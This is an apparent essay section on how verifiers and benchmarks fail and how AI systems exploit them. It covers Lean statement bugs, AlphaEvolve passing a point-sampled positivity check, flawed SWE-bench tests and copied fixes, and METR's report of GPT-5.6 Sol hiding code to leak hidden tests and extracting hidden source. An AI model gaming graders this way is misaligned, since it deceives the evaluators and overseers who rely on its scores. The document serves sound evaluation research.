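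The paper attributes this pass to the Lean 4.9.0 bug, which it credits Ren and colleagues with documenting. That explanation doesn't fit well with the four steps above, because if Lean had never recorded the theorem, it should have had no axioms to list. More simply, the proof may have passed because the server searched for a word that the source code did not contain. In that case, the fault was in the scan, and a newer version of Lean would not necessarily fix it. Listing the axioms is useful either way, because it checks the finished proof.

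Even a perfect kernel checks only the formal statement it receives. An earlier version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean, included a problem about an infinite word that repeats every N letters. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N was also a period. But in Lean's definition every sequence has period 0, so the assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that had nothing to do with the problem. The bug test can catch this if the standard is the original problem in ordinary language, because the formal statement is then a faulty translation.

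### Gaps between the points a verifier checks

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to propose changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applied it to many mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One cause was a leaky verifier, which checked a condition that should hold everywhere, such as positivity, only at separate points. Another was unreliable answers from cheap language models.

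An invented example shows how the first kind works. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx)

passes, because the sine is zero at every checkpoint and f equals 0.01 there. Halfway between two checkpoints, f is −0.99. A finer grid would catch this function, but the optimiser could then find one that wiggles faster.

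A safer verifier uses a limit on the slope. If the function's slope is never steeper than L and the checkpoints are a distance d apart, every point is within d/2 of a checkpoint, so the function can be at most L × d/2 below its value at the nearest checkpoint. If its value at every checkpoint is at least L × d/2, the function cannot be negative anywhere. In the example, L is 10π, or about 31.4, and d is 0.1, so the verifier would require values of at least 1.57. The function's value of 0.01 is far too low. The method works only if the rules limit the slope or the verifier can calculate it.

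It is unclear whether the original check has a bug. If the programmer believed that eleven points were enough to guarantee positivity, the check does not do what it was meant to do. If the programmer knew it was approximate, it resembles the grader that tests only whether a list is in order. Many verifiers are probably somewhere in between, like the physics engines whose approximations were good enough until an optimiser exploited them. In every case, the mathematical claim is false, and a stricter check is needed before anyone publishes such a claim.

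### Tests that reject correct work

A faulty grader can also lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that one problem in ProverBench, a benchmark from DeepSeek, swaps two variables in the solution of an equation, so no prover can prove the intended result. Their automatic checks of 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which came with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample. They warn against reading these totals as error rates, because several of the versions are copies of the same benchmark.

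The best-documented cases come from SWE-bench, in which an agent receives a problem report from a real open-source project and must fix the problem by changing the code. The grader runs hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner set of 500 tasks, after three software engineers reviewed each candidate task.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%). That percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had struggled with, but the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

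In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one task was to add type information to the diagrams that a program draws of Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description did not mention, so an agent that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One task described a single fault in the function `nthroot_mod`, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

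The reliance check can miss the advantage these flaws give. An agent that somehow uses the name `get_annotation` passes both before and after the test is repaired, so its measured reliance on the flaw is zero. An agent that chose another name passes only after the repair. Neither solution is an exploit, but before the repair the flaw makes the first agent score higher for equally good work.

The models most likely get the unstated details from memory. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so the models had seen some of the tasks in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced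 it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents supervised by researchers then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

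Among these flaws, low-coverage tests make a task easier because they let incomplete work pass. They were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. About 23% to 25% of the tasks are broken mainly in other ways that could penalise correct work. This roughly agrees with an independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, partly because some tests require exact class names.

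The best pass rate OpenAI reports, 80.3%, or 587 tasks, is hard to explain if these figures are right. On the agents' count, only 531 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, of which at most about 30 had low-coverage tests. On the engineers' count, it passed at least 105 broken tasks, of which at most about 69 had low-coverage tests. So at least 26 passes on the agents' count, or 36 on the engineers', came on tasks whose tests or descriptions should have made passing difficult. Some may have been lucky guesses, and some of the tasks may not be as broken as the reviewers thought, but memorised answers are an obvious possible explanation.

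Sometimes an agent can pass a faulty test only by matching its error. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, includes programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. For example, a test may require a 0 in the answer when the problem asks for positive integers. A program that returns the 0 relies on a bug, so the bug test classes it as an exploit. *EvilGenie* found much higher rates of reward hacking on the nine problems with contradictory or arbitrary tests, but calls the desirable behaviour debatable. The most useful response is probably to report the contradiction, but a grader that only runs tests cannot reward that.

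### Looking up the answer

An agent can also find the real fix and copy it. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a language model to classify 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's bundled version history for the later change that fixed the problem. The model may have mislabelled a few runs, but the pattern is too common to be a labelling error.

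Copied answers are correct, so they would pass even a perfect grader. Whether the bug test catches them depends on what the environment was supposed to contain. OpenAI describes SWE-bench as giving the model only the problem report and the project as it stood before the fix. If the version history includes later changes, the environment departs from that description, and using those changes relies on a bug. But a public website that shows a public fix is working properly, so copying from it relies on no bug, and the team has to forbid or block the search. The same copied fix could therefore be an exploit or not under this test, depending on where the agent found it, although it is equally weak evidence of the agent's ability to fix code.

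### One model, three time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had to make such rulings when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

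METR defines cheating as improving a result "by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment" or by using strategies that the task disallows, rather than solving the task within the expected constraints. The first part of this definition is close to the bug test. The second part covers cases with no bug, such as a forbidden web search, but applies only if someone stated or at least implied the rule. The bug test alone would have missed some of what METR counts as cheating.

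The treatment of the cheating attempts changed the result enormously:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 30 hours. It solves two properly, fails two and cheats on six. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 20%, so its time horizon is probably shorter than 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer. If the six tasks are discarded, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 30 hours, but that estimate rests on only four tasks. In METR's data, discarding the attempts that involved cheating left none for several of the long tasks that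 matter most.

Each treatment also makes an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks properly, counting it as success assumes that it could have solved all of them, and discarding the tasks assumes that they were no harder or easier for the model than the rest. None of these assumptions is likely to be exactly true. Rerunning the tasks with the bugs fixed and the forbidden strategies blocked would test them, although the model might then find another shortcut.

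METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Because the estimate changed by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was counted, METR had to rely on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

### When exploiting a bug is the assignment

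In a security exercise, the agent is supposed to exploit a bug. In a common format, the organisers hide a short string, called a flag, inside a practice system, and the agent proves that it broke in by reporting the flag. Every proper solution depends on a bug in the environment, so the bug test would class all of them as exploits. It is more useful to ask whether the agent used the bug the organisers intended.

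Suppose an exercise concerns a faulty login form on a practice server. One agent gets the flag by exploiting the form. A second gets it through a different flaw in the server that the organisers did not know about. A third finds a copy of the flag that the organisers left in a public folder by mistake. As with the Q\*bert score, whether a result counts depends on the purpose of the exercise. If the exercise is meant to measure skill with login forms, only the first result counts. If it is meant to find out whether an agent can break into a server, the second is at least as impressive. Finding the copy in the public folder is poor evidence of either ability.

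Investigators can adapt the reliance check to these exercises by repairing the intended bug and running the agent again. In a well-designed exercise, the agent should now fail. If it still gets the flag, there is another way in, and the investigator should read the record of the first run to see which route the agent took. The organisers can run the same check before the exercise starts and remove any stray copies of the flag they find.

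Some security work has no intended bug. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, mentions a project that used the language models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six vulnerabilities in NGINX, a widely used web server. Nobody had planted them, so the assignment could only name the software and ask for any real flaw in it. The judge must then confirm that each reported flaw exists in NGINX and not just in the test set-up. Permission is a separate question, because an agent that attacks systems outside its assignment acts without authorisation, whichever bug it uses.
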